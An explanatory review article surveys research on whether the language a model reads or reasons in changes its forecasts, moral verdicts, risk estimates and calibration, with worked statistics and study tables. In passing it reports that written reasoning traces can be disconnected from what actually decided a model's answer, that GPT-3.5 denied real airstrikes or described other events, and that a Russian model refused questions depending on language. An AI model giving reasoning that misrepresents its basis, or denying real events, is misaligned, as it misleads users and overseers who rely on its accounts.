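# Does the language a model reasons in change its forecasts and risk judgments?

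## What is the language a model reasons in?

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting one fragment at a time. They take questions in dozens of languages, and people use them to estimate how likely events are, think through moral problems and get advice on risky decisions. Their answers sometimes depend on the language of the exchange, which matters for all of these uses.

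In one case from *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026), a model judged a dispute in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. The model sided against the parents when given the story in English, but supported them when given a standard Chinese translation. Li and colleagues also paired the English story with reasoning in Chinese, and the Chinese story with reasoning in English. The model supported the parents when it reasoned in Chinese and sided against them when it reasoned in English, whichever language the story was in.

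"The model was used in Chinese" is ambiguous because it could refer to the language of the input, the reasoning or the answer. The input language is the language of the question or scenario. The reasoning language is the language of the working that the model writes out before it answers. The answer language is the language of the final reply, which is the part most users read. The network processes and produces all this text through arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which need not correspond to any human language.

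The language a model reasons in can easily differ from the language of its prompt and answer. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on questions about a German role-playing game. The questions, the passages from the game's sourcebooks and the required answers were all in German, but the model reasoned in English by default. In one example, the English reasoning affected the German answer, which misspelled the name of a river, the Südask, as "Sudask".

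### Chain of thought and its default language

Researchers call a model's written reasoning a chain of thought. Users once had to ask for it through chain-of-thought prompting, which Ariel, Hadad and colleagues describe in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) as asking a model to reason in writing before answering. Newer "reasoning models" write this text without being asked, usually between two markers that separate it from the reply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that during this process the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons approaches that fail. This text can affect the answer because the model predicts each new piece of text from everything already written, including its own reasoning.

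It has become difficult to stop a model from reasoning. Ariel and colleagues told 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to show no working, but the models still answered at length about a third of the time. Users can no longer switch off reasoning in flagship models, so these models reason in some language whether or not the user chose it.

Models most often reason in English. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge recorded the language of both reasoning and answer for several open-weight models. On INCLUDE, a set of multiple-choice questions about regional knowledge, Qwen3-32B answered in the user's language but reasoned in English 89 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the language of the question. The range was 91 to 99 percent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 92 to 100 percent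 for the Chinese model GLM-4.7. According to a 2025 paper, *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, a model usually takes in the question, often translating it first, reasons in its dominant reasoning language, and replies in the language of the question.

There are exceptions. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reasoned in the question's own language every time on INCLUDE, yet mostly in English on translated competition mathematics, so one model can have different defaults for different tasks. MiMo-V2-Flash used the question's language from 33 to 100 percent of the time. In a small sample from the medical benchmark *HealMed* (2026), HuatuoGPT-o1-72B wrote all 15 traces for Chinese prompts in Chinese and seven of nine for Japanese prompts in Japanese, but all seven for Thai prompts in English. Partial switching also occurs. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai,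 2026) reports that only 33 to 43 percent of Qwen-3-8B's traces on Japanese tasks contained any Japanese, even though a single hiragana character was enough to count.

A model told to reason in a particular language may not do so. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) instructed models to think in the language of the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, told in German to think in German, used German for about 5 percent of its reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues wrote the first few words of the reasoning in German and let the model continue, the German share rose to 81 percent, though this method often reduces accuracy somewhat.

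All of these counts come from open-weight models, whose traces researchers can read in full. Evidence on commercial models is thinner. Li and colleagues could not get Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash or OpenAI's o4-mini to reason in Chinese, even with an explicit instruction. In October 2025, Anthropic told developers that Claude's extended thinking "performs best in English", though final outputs could be in any language Claude supports. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page recommends a standing instruction such as "Always respond in French", but this concerns the language of the answer, so a fluent French reply does not show that the model also reasoned in French.

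### What the written reasoning leaves hidden

An English trace does not prove that the network computed in English, or even that the written steps produced the answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model write out its full reasoning on a school mathematics problem, then kept only a fraction of the steps and asked for an immediate answer. With no written steps, the largest model they tested was right about a fifth of the time in several widely used languages. Most of the early correct answers came before the solution had appeared in the visible text. On competition problems, early correct answers nearly disappeared, which suggests that the written steps contribute to the answer when the task is hard.

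Liu and colleagues also used the "logit lens", a technique that converts a network's intermediate state into the words it would produce if the computation stopped there. The intermediate steps toward the answer looked much the same across 11 languages and broadly followed the English pattern. Jinnai applied the same technique to two related models, one trained to reason in Japanese and one whose reasoning moves toward English. The two models looked alike through most layers and differed in the last few. Jinnai treats this result as only suggestive, and the method could not distinguish Japanese from Chinese characters.

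Zhao and colleagues review older experiments on English traces in which researchers planted a bias in the prompt or an error in the trace. The researchers found that the stated reasoning can be disconnected from what decided the answer. Li and colleagues therefore define reasoning language as the language of the written output and make no claim about the underlying computation, and the term is best used in that sense.

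### Matched and mismatched conditions

In an ordinary multilingual test, the tester asks a model a question in English, asks it again in another language such as Japanese, and compares the answers. What the comparison measures depends on which language the model reasons in by default. If the model reasons in the language of the question, the input and reasoning languages change together. If it always reasons in English, only the input language changes, and a tester who doesn't read the reasoning traces won't know this.

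To separate the effect of the input language from that of the reasoning language, an experiment must include conditions where the two differ. Two languages give four combinations, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests all four. In its board-game scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advises a fictional nuclear-armed state that is already winning against an opponent that cannot retaliate. Touchent ran each combination 30 times.

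| Input language | Reasoning language | Condition | Runs recommending launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | matched | 93% |
| English | Japanese | mismatched | 37% |
| Japanese | English | mismatched | 80% |
| Japanese | Japanese | matched | 7% |

Switching the reasoning from English to Japanese while keeping the input in English cut launches from 93 to 37 percent. The scenario was the same English text both times, so translation cannot explain the drop. Switching the input to Japanese while keeping the reasoning in English cut launches from 93 to 80 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 30 runs. The gap was widest, 93 against 7 percent, between the two conditions in which the input and reasoning languages matched, but comparing only those two cannot show which change caused it. The two effects also do not simply add up, since switching the input to Japanese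 cut launches from 37 to 7 percent when the reasoning was in Japanese, more than twice the drop when the reasoning was in English.

Many studies test only some of the four combinations of question language and reasoning language. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, tested three. To test comprehension, they kept the reasoning in English and compared English questions with questions in another language, such as Swahili. To test reasoning, they kept the questions in Swahili and compared English reasoning with Swahili reasoning. They did not pair English questions with Swahili reasoning, so their design cannot show whether the reasoning language has the same effect on an English question. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) covers all four combinations for mathematics, but the standing instructions are always in the reasoning language, so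 the instruction language and reasoning language vary together.

Telling a model which language to reason in can itself change its behaviour. With Touchent's plain English prompt, the model launched in 40 percent of runs. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised that to 93 percent, even though the language stayed the same. A fair comparison between languages therefore includes a language instruction in both conditions. Models may also ignore the instruction. When Li and colleagues asked for English reasoning about Chinese stories, compliance ranged from 0 to 97 percent depending on the model.

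### Which judgments have a right answer

A difference between languages means different things for different kinds of judgment. A forecast answers a question, such as whether the Bank of Japan will raise its policy rate before July 2027, that has no answer today but will have one by a known date. Forecasters say such a question "resolves".

An estimate of a past fact, such as the population of Osaka in 1950, is quick to score because the answer is already known, but a good score may reflect memory more than judgment. Knowledge tests contain many questions like this, and the strongest models now do about equally well on them in many languages. Anthropic reports that on one such test, Global-MMLU, Claude Fable 5.2 keeps between 98.5 and 99.8 percent of its English score in 14 other languages. Similar scores on these tests do not establish that a model will give the same probability or advice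 across languages when a question has no known answer.

The probability of a nuclear war before 2100 is one of those harder cases, because nobody can score an estimate against the outcome in time to use the result. If a model gives 5 percent in English and 15 percent in Arabic, an analyst can show that the two estimates conflict but not which is more accurate.

A moral verdict has no resolution date. Li and colleagues compare their models' verdicts with those of a Reddit community, which found the poster at fault in 53.6 percent of the English-language dilemmas. The community's verdicts are a useful point of comparison, but they are one group's opinions, and a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong.

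A recommended action depends on both values and beliefs about consequences. In Touchent's game, launching is the optimal move by design because it guarantees victory at no risk, and by that standard the runs with Japanese reasoning did worse. Few people would call that a failure, and whether it is one depends on values that the prompt doesn't specify.

### Calibration, the Brier score and run-to-run variation

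Two measures are standard when the outcomes are known. One is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a model gives 70 percent to each of 100 events and about 70 of them occur, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 occur, it is overconfident. For factual questions, calibration compares the stated probabilities with how often the model's answers are right.

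The Brier score measures how far forecasts are from outcomes. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all questions, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose a model gives an event an 80 percent chance in English and 60 percent in Japanese. The English forecast scores 0.04 and the Japanese 0.16 if the event happens, compared with 0.64 and 0.36 if it does not. Because the better score on a single question depends on how that event turned out, only an average over many questions can show that one language forecasts better.

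The two measures can rank models differently. If seven of ten events occur, a model that gives each event a 70 percent chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A model that gives 90 percent to the seven that occur and 10 percent to the other three is slightly underconfident but scores better, at 0.01, because it distinguishes the events that occur from those that don't. A model's forecasts in two languages could likewise be equally well calibrated but differ in usefulness.

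Any such comparison also needs a baseline for run-to-run variation. Models usually draw each fragment partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a language effect has to exceed that variation. Touchent's plain English prompt produced 12 launches and 18 decisions to hold back in 30 runs. Two runs of that prompt would disagree about half the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48), so someone who asked once in English and once in Japanese could easily mistake chance for an effect of language. The Japanese prompt produced no launches in 30 runs, a difference far larger than chance would give.

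The same reasoning applies to the flip rate, the share of items whose verdict changes between two conditions. If 10 percent of verdicts flip between two identical English runs, language can explain little of a 12 percent flip rate between English and Chinese. Li and colleagues ran each condition once, with the model's "temperature" set to zero to suppress random sampling. This reduces the variation but doesn't measure what remains, so the single pair of paternity-test verdicts is weak evidence, and the evidence for a language effect has to come from the study's many other dilemmas.

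## Do estimates and forecasts of events change with the language?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would require translating forecasting questions that have resolved, controlling the language in which the model reasons, and comparing the Brier scores. The nearest studies cover death tolls in past airstrikes, scores for countries' histories, reports of human-rights violations, and the probability of an AI catastrophe. Their results differ on how much language matters, partly because the studies varied different things.

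### The missing test of forecasts

Benchmarks that score models' forecasts draw heavily on English-language websites. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, collected 2,256 resolved questions from Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities and update them until the answer is known. The questions are all in English, and ask whether something will happen, when, or how much. Yuan and colleagues leave multilingual questions to future work and expect that people may express uncertainty and interpret probabilities differently across languages.

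*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the betting market Polymarket. Each model receives only the question and returns a probability. The paper compares the Brier scores of pairs of models on the questions both answered, and examines how scores vary with the subject and the timing of the event relative to the model's training. The same paired comparison would work for one model in two languages if someone translated the questions and checked which language the model reasoned in.

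Such a test needs many questions, because even a sizeable error raises the average Brier score only slightly. Suppose that each event in a set has a true chance of 50 percent, and that a model forecasts 50 percent in English and 60 percent in Japanese. The English forecasts score 0.25 whatever happens. The Japanese forecasts score 0.16 when the event occurs and 0.36 when it doesn't, so they average about 0.26. The error adds only 0.01 per question on average, while chance moves each Japanese score up or down by 0.10. With 100 independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.10/√100 = 0.01, which is as large as the effect. With 400 questions, it falls to 0.005, so the effect is twice the standard error and begins to be distinguishable from chance. A set of 3,000 would be ample. The events must also fall after the end of the model's training, or the model may have learned the outcomes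 from its training data.

Two studies give reason to expect some difference. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) tested 11 models on questions of local interest in 31 languages, using human translations to and from English. The language of the question substantially affected whether the models could answer it, and a forecast about a Thai election may depend on such local facts. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that language also predicts calibration error, even after adjusting for accuracy. But these results concern questions with known answers, and a forecast also depends on how the model weighs what it knows.

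Two studies address this question more directly because they score estimates in two languages against a known answer. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3 assessed the same cases from English and Chinese prompts. GPT-4o underestimated 43 cases only when the prompt was in Chinese, and 11 only when it was in English. For Qwen3, the counts were 46 and 17. GPT-4o made more overestimates in English, while Qwen3 made equal numbers in each language.

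The other study, *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), tested how well models reproduce answers to Zuobiao, a Chinese survey of political opinions. Chinese prompts did not consistently make the models more accurate than English prompts, so the local language is not a reliable choice even for questions about the people who speak it. Chinese prompts helped most models on questions about capitalism, and GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 on individualism, but gave DeepSeek-V3 no notable advantage on most tasks.

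### Death tolls in four languages

The most detailed evidence on numerical estimates comes from a study of an old model, GPT-3.5, which powered early versions of ChatGPT. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked the model how many people had died in particular airstrikes. They asked in the attacker's language and in the language of the group under attack: Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes, and Turkish and Kurmanji, a widely spoken form of Kurdish, for Turkish strikes on Kurdish targets.

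For each conflict, Steinert and Kazenwadel drew 50 strikes at random from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which records the date and place of violent events. For example, they asked GPT-3.5 how many people died in an Israeli strike on the Nuseirat refugee camp on 21 August 2014. GPT-3.5 translated both the questions and an accompanying instruction to act as an expert in quantitative military history. It then answered each question 50 times in each language, with some randomness in its output. Steinert and Kazenwadel had the answers translated back into English, coded them by hand, and asked native speakers to check a sample.

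On average, the estimates were 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33 percent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with standard errors of 11 and 12 percentage points. In an earlier version of the paper, Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023) found a gap of 27 percent, but they covered only ten strikes per conflict and asked each question ten times.

Steinert and Kazenwadel calculated these percentages by dividing the gap between the two estimates for each strike by their average. With *a* for the Arabic estimate and *h* for the Hebrew one, the formula is (*a* − *h*) / ((*a* + *h*)/2). If the Arabic estimate is 10 deaths, a 34 percent gap means the Hebrew estimate is about 7.1, which is 29 percent lower rather than 34 percent.

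The averages leave out evasive answers, in which GPT-3.5 denied that the strike had happened or described a different event. Steinert and Kazenwadel counted 50 such answers in Hebrew versus seven in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish versus none in Kurdish. Treating them as estimates of zero deaths would widen the average gap to more than 50 percent. Many of the Turkish answers described 13 dead Turkish soldiers in a cave, although the question was about a Turkish attack on Kurds. These answers seem to come from reports of the alleged execution of 13 Turkish captives by the Kurdish militant group PKK in February 2021.

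The amount of text available in each language doesn't explain which language gave the lower estimate. Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew, and Kurmanji has far fewer than Turkish, yet the estimate was lower in the attacker's language both times.

The higher estimates were not more accurate. Steinert and Kazenwadel checked Arabic news reports from the days after the Israeli strikes and found that the reported deaths matched the Uppsala record. GPT-3.5's figures were significantly higher than those in the news reports in both Arabic and Hebrew. Among the answers that gave a number, the Hebrew ones were therefore probably closer to the truth on average, although denying a real strike is arguably a worse error than inflating its death toll. Steinert and Kazenwadel suspect that the model used figures from larger, better-reported attacks, and that which attacks these were depended on the coverage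 in each language. A model's account of past violence may therefore be an unreliable basis for forecasting more of it, especially where coverage is thin.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of input language from that of reasoning language, because each conversation was entirely in one language and GPT-3.5 wrote no reasoning before it answered.

Steinert and Kazenwadel also ran a smaller test on GPT-4, with ten strikes per conflict. Estimates were again higher in Arabic and Kurdish, and evasive answers more common in Hebrew and Turkish. Overall, GPT-4 gave fewer evasive answers and fewer exact numbers than GPT-3.5. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The 34 percent figure is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and many current models can look up a strike on the web.

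### Newer models on the war in Ukraine

More recent models still respond differently across languages when the subject is a war, but the evidence concerns opinions. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, ten times each in 112 languages. Half the statements favoured Russia's case and half favoured Ukraine's. Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a balance between −100 and 100.

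The balance was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. The models' ratings favored Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. Some of the statements are about causes, such as whether NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the war. An analyst might well base a forecast on such a rating, but no one will ever be able to tell from the outcome which language gave the right one.

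Whether a model answers at all can also depend on the language. Samokhodskyi's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* reports a test of six models on seven questions tied to Russian propaganda, in which the language of the question affected how likely the answers were to contain disinformation. One of the models, Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, refused to answer the questions in English, according to Euronews (2026). Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) reports the reverse, with Alice declining in Russian to name who started the war, then answering "Russia" when told to reply in English. This was a single exchange, and asking again in Russian might also have produced that answer.

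### Scores for countries' histories

Language made much less difference in Songhori's (2026) *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, which had four models score the power of the state and of civil society from 0 to 10 in 12 countries, decade by decade. The scores quantify a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue in *The Narrow Corridor* that liberty lasts where the state and civil society are both strong and keep each other in check. For each decade, a model first listed the main events and trends, then gave its scores while able to see the earlier decades' scores.

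Songhori then repeated the exercise for France, China, Iran, Chile and Lebanon, with prompts translated into the language most closely tied to each country, such as Persian for Iran. The scores, averaged over the four models, changed little. A country's position in a typical decade differed by 0.3 to 0.5 points between the English and translated versions, with the largest shift for Iran. The timing of gains and losses in state or society power also matched closely between the two versions, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.99.

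This is weaker evidence against a language effect than it looks, because the models often wrote their reasoning in English even when the prompt was in another language. In those cases Songhori was comparing, for example, English and Persian prompts that were both followed by English reasoning. Songhori therefore treats the shifts as a lower bound on the models' sensitivity to language. In Touchent's nuclear scenario, most of the language effect came from the reasoning, so a test that changed only the language of the input would have missed most of it.

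Other parts of the design also make stable scores more likely. Averaging over four models can hide shifts in opposite directions. The models also had a detailed rubric that defined each range of scores, whereas GPT-3.5 had to produce a death toll for one airstrike without such guidance. Revolutions and coups are better documented than most airstrikes, so language may matter more when a model has little information about an event. However, the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this.

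It is also unclear how much of the small shift comes from language. Songhori compares the shift with the disagreement between models, which is larger, but not with the difference between two English runs. There is also no true score for the power of Iranian society in the 1970s, so the experiment measures consistency across languages and cannot show which language version is more accurate.

### Identifying human-rights violations

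Classification is easier to score because human annotators have labelled the texts. Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, asked six models whether texts described human-rights violations. The texts were 1,000 Telegram posts in Russian and Ukrainian about the war and 1,000 English news items, half of them about attacks on human-rights defenders.

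The texts stayed in their original languages, and only the language of the instructions changed. Professionals translated the instructions into languages including Russian, Chinese and two low-resource languages, Lingala and Burmese. The models had to answer only "Yes" or "No", so the experiment tests the effect of the instructions' language without any written reasoning.

The table shows each model's average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses violations or raises false alarms. The last column shows the share of instruction languages in which the model's verdicts differed significantly from those it gave under English instructions.

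| Model | Average F1 | Standard deviation across languages | Languages with a significant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash-2.0 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.69 | 0.03 | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.66 | 0.05 | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.56 | 0.15 | 100% |

Nemkova and colleagues conclude that language has a negligible practical effect on the first four models. The F1 scores support this, but the McNemar's test results in the last column support it less. The test uses only the texts where two sets of verdicts disagree, and measures whether the changes lean one way. By this test, DeepSeek-V3's verdicts shifted in every language tested, and Claude Sonnet 4's in five out of six.

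A model can answer "Yes" more often and keep nearly the same F1, because it catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. With a thousand texts, the test can detect shifts too small to matter to someone reading individual reports. Those shifts could matter more to an organisation that compares totals from offices whose instructions to the model are in different languages, since part of the difference in totals would come from the prompt.

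The two smallest models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, had more obvious problems. With instructions in Lingala and Burmese, they scored below 0.60 and flagged more than 80 percent of the texts that contained no violation, while Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 0.83. Nemkova and colleagues attribute the gap to alignment, meaning further training to follow instructions, more than to size. Six models are too few to support that claim, and the two unstable ones are small and had already been trained to follow instructions.

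### The probability of an AI catastrophe

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. AI researchers who had answered the same question in an earlier survey gave a median of 5 percent, but their answers varied far more, with the middle 90 percent between 0 and 70 percent.

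Kauk used a single English prompt, so the agreement between models does not show that any of them would give the same answer in Chinese or Arabic. The models may be repeating figures from English-language surveys. About 18 percent of their explanations referred to polls, researchers, forecasters or other experts, and Kauk doubts that the estimates are independent judgments. It is unclear whether a model would use the same figures in another language.

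Kauk's survey varied how much the models reasoned, but not the language they reasoned in. Their best estimates barely changed between no reasoning and the maximum setting, although more reasoning raised the upper end of their plausible range. The small effect on best estimates may not carry over to a change of language.

The survey also helps in judging how many runs a comparison between languages would need. Kauk sent the prompt five times to each model at each reasoning setting and found a reliability of 0.54 for a single run. This means that 54% of the variation in single answers reflected lasting differences between models and settings, and the rest was run-to-run noise. Averaging five runs raised the reliability to 0.85, as the standard formula predicts: (5 × 0.54) / (1 + 4 × 0.54) ≈ 0.85.

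The models' five-run averages had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, and a reliability of 0.85 means that about 15 percent of their variance is due to chance. The chance variance of a single run is five times as large, so one model's answers would typically vary by roughly √(5 × 0.15 × 4.6²), or 4 points. A gap between 8 percent in one English run and 13 percent in one Arabic run would therefore be no larger than two English runs might produce. Averages of five runs in each language would still typically differ by two or three points by chance, so detecting a small language effect would take more runs or many models.

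Kauk also found that models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than those from American developers. Their odds were 1.25 times as high, which would turn a 10 percent estimate into about 12 percent. All the models answered the same English prompt, so this is a difference between developers. It could reflect training data or later adjustments to the models. To measure an effect of language, researchers would have to also ask the same models in Chinese and check which language they reasoned in.

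## Is a stated probability equally reliable in every language?

A model that gives an event an 80 percent chance in both English and Swahili may be more reliable in one language than the other. On factual questions, models' confidence is usually a better guide to their accuracy in English than in other languages. The size of the difference depends on the language, the model and how the tester measures the model's confidence.

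### Four ways to read a model's confidence

A tester can measure a model's confidence in several ways. Suppose the model has to choose between four options, A to D. Before it writes a letter, it assigns a probability to every fragment of text that could come next. If the four letters receive 0.72, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.02, the tester can rescale them to sum to one, which gives A a confidence of 0.72/0.90 = 0.80. Researchers call this measure token probability. The tester can also ask the question ten times and count how often the model picks the same option, ask it to state a percentage, or ask for a phrase such as "probably" and convert that into a number using human readers' judgments.

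These measures of confidence often disagree. A percentage or a "probably" is text that the model predicts, so it need not match the probabilities the model used to generate its answer. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross found that models favoured percentages that are multiples of five. Models sometimes expressed less than 25 percent confidence in an answer, although a random guess among four options is right 25 percent of the time. Training models to follow instructions improved the calibration of their percentages and phrases, but worsened the calibration of confidence estimates based on token probabilities and repeated answers.

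Asking a model for its confidence can also change its answer. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared asking for only an answer letter with asking for a letter and a confidence percentage. On exam questions in African languages, the two prompts produced the same choice only 73 percent of the time.

Token probabilities are a weaker measure of confidence when a model answers in its own words, because they partly reflect how ordinary the phrasing is. Terranova and colleagues found that confidence phrases were better calibrated than token probabilities on open questions, but worse on multiple-choice ones. Users of many commercial models can't see token probabilities, so they have to rely on what the model writes.

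### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

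Zero is perfect. Here is an invented example with 100 answers in three bins:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.8 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The error is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. It doesn't show the direction of the gaps, though this model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. The result also depends on how the tester draws the bins, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

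Perfectly calibrated confidence can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

### English compared with other languages

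Terranova and colleagues tested 23 variants of open-weight models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. The questions needed no regional knowledge, and the instructions were in the same language as the question. When results were averaged across the methods of measuring the models' confidence, calibration was best in English, and significantly better than in every other language except French.

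Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated answers, phrases and finally stated percentages. This is a problem for forecasting, where users usually ask for a stated percentage. Terranova and colleagues compared every pair of languages on four measures, including accuracy. They found significant differences in 46 of 84 comparisons for token probabilities but only 10 of 84 for stated percentages, which varied so much that any effect of language was hard to detect.

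Grimbly found a much larger gap between English and 16 African languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 exam questions that professionals translated from English. Seven open-weight models answered them, with these expected calibration errors:

| | Token probability | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| African languages | 0.429 | 0.561 |

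The models got about 36 percent of the African-language questions right. If almost all of the 0.561 error is overconfidence, their stated confidence averaged more than 90 percent.

Stated percentages had the larger error in African languages for six of the seven models, but the difference ranged from almost nothing for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.286 for Llama-3.1-8B. The difference was still 0.105 on questions where both prompts led to the same answer, so changed answers cannot fully explain it. The result may not extend to other tasks. On AfriXNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the two readings had nearly the same error. Grimbly also wrote all the instructions in English, so a model might receive a question in Yoruba and a request for a percentage in English.

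Newer and mostly larger models have smaller gaps between languages, at least when they are built to report probabilities. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Companies use such models to route requests or block harmful ones. On matched questions in 13 languages, accuracy averaged 3.5 percentage points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. In Tamil, accuracy was 7.8 points lower and confidence 5.0 points lower. A confidence cut-off that gave 95 percent accuracy among accepted answers in English gave 90 percent in Tamil, doubling the error rate.

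Accuracy losses in Tamil varied widely between models. All eight models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. The two groups differed little in German and Spanish. One model's result in a low-resource language is therefore a poor guide to how another model will perform, even one with similar scores in English.

There is little public evidence on the calibration of flagship commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the reports gives a calibration score, even for English, though they cover dozens of tests.

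### Weaker confidence or harder questions?

A translated question may be harder for a model than the English original, and a model's confidence is less reliable on hard questions in any language. On AfriMMLU, the AUROC of token probability was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Grimbly tried to measure how much of that gap comes from difficulty.

One comparison kept only the hardest English questions, with the cutoff set so that English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages. The AUROC gap almost disappeared, because the models' confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers were right on those English questions. Another comparison scored each English question by how often other models got it wrong, sorted the questions into ten levels of difficulty, and compared the languages within each level. Between 54 and 91 percent of the gap remained, depending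 on which models set the difficulty scores and how Grimbly weighted the levels.

In the second result, "equal difficulty" means that the English versions of the questions were equally difficult. The models still got fewer questions right in African languages at almost every level. Grimbly therefore concludes that the remaining gap could come from weaker confidence in African languages or from questions that are harder in translation.

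The distinction matters less to someone deciding which answers to trust. If a model answered only the questions it was most confident about, it could answer just 7.6 percent of the African-language questions while keeping its error rate at the English level. Grimbly also used questions with known answers to fit a correction to the confidence scores in each language. This cut the calibration error of token probability from 0.43 to about 0.05, but didn't change the share of questions the model could answer, because the scores stayed in the same order.

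The translator can also affect the size of the gap. Du and colleagues tested models on the same questions translated by humans and by a language model. Accuracy was higher on the model's translations in all 23 comparisons. On a reading test in Tamil, scores were 15.3 points lower than in English with the human translation and 6.2 points lower with the model's. An English test translated by a language model may therefore understate the gap that users would encounter.

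### The language of the request for confidence

The question, the answer and the prompt asking for the model's confidence can each be in a different language. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) varied all three separately, testing ten small open-weight models in six languages. They showed each model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and took the probability of the word "True" as the model's confidence.

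Changing only the language of this last request shifted the expected calibration error by up to 0.04. The answers stayed the same, so differences in accuracy or difficulty cannot explain the shift. It is small compared with the average errors, which ranged from 0.27 to 0.37, but the confidence given to a single answer could change completely. One correct French answer received a confidence of 1.00 when the request was in English or French and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. Yeom and colleagues kept the words "True" and "False" in English throughout, which may have contributed to the effect.

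Some of the miscalibration may arise in the network's later layers. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that calibration in English improved up to the last layer of the networks tested. In many other languages, it was best about three-quarters of the way through or later, then worsened towards the output. In these languages, earlier layers may therefore indicate the model's accuracy better than its final probabilities do.

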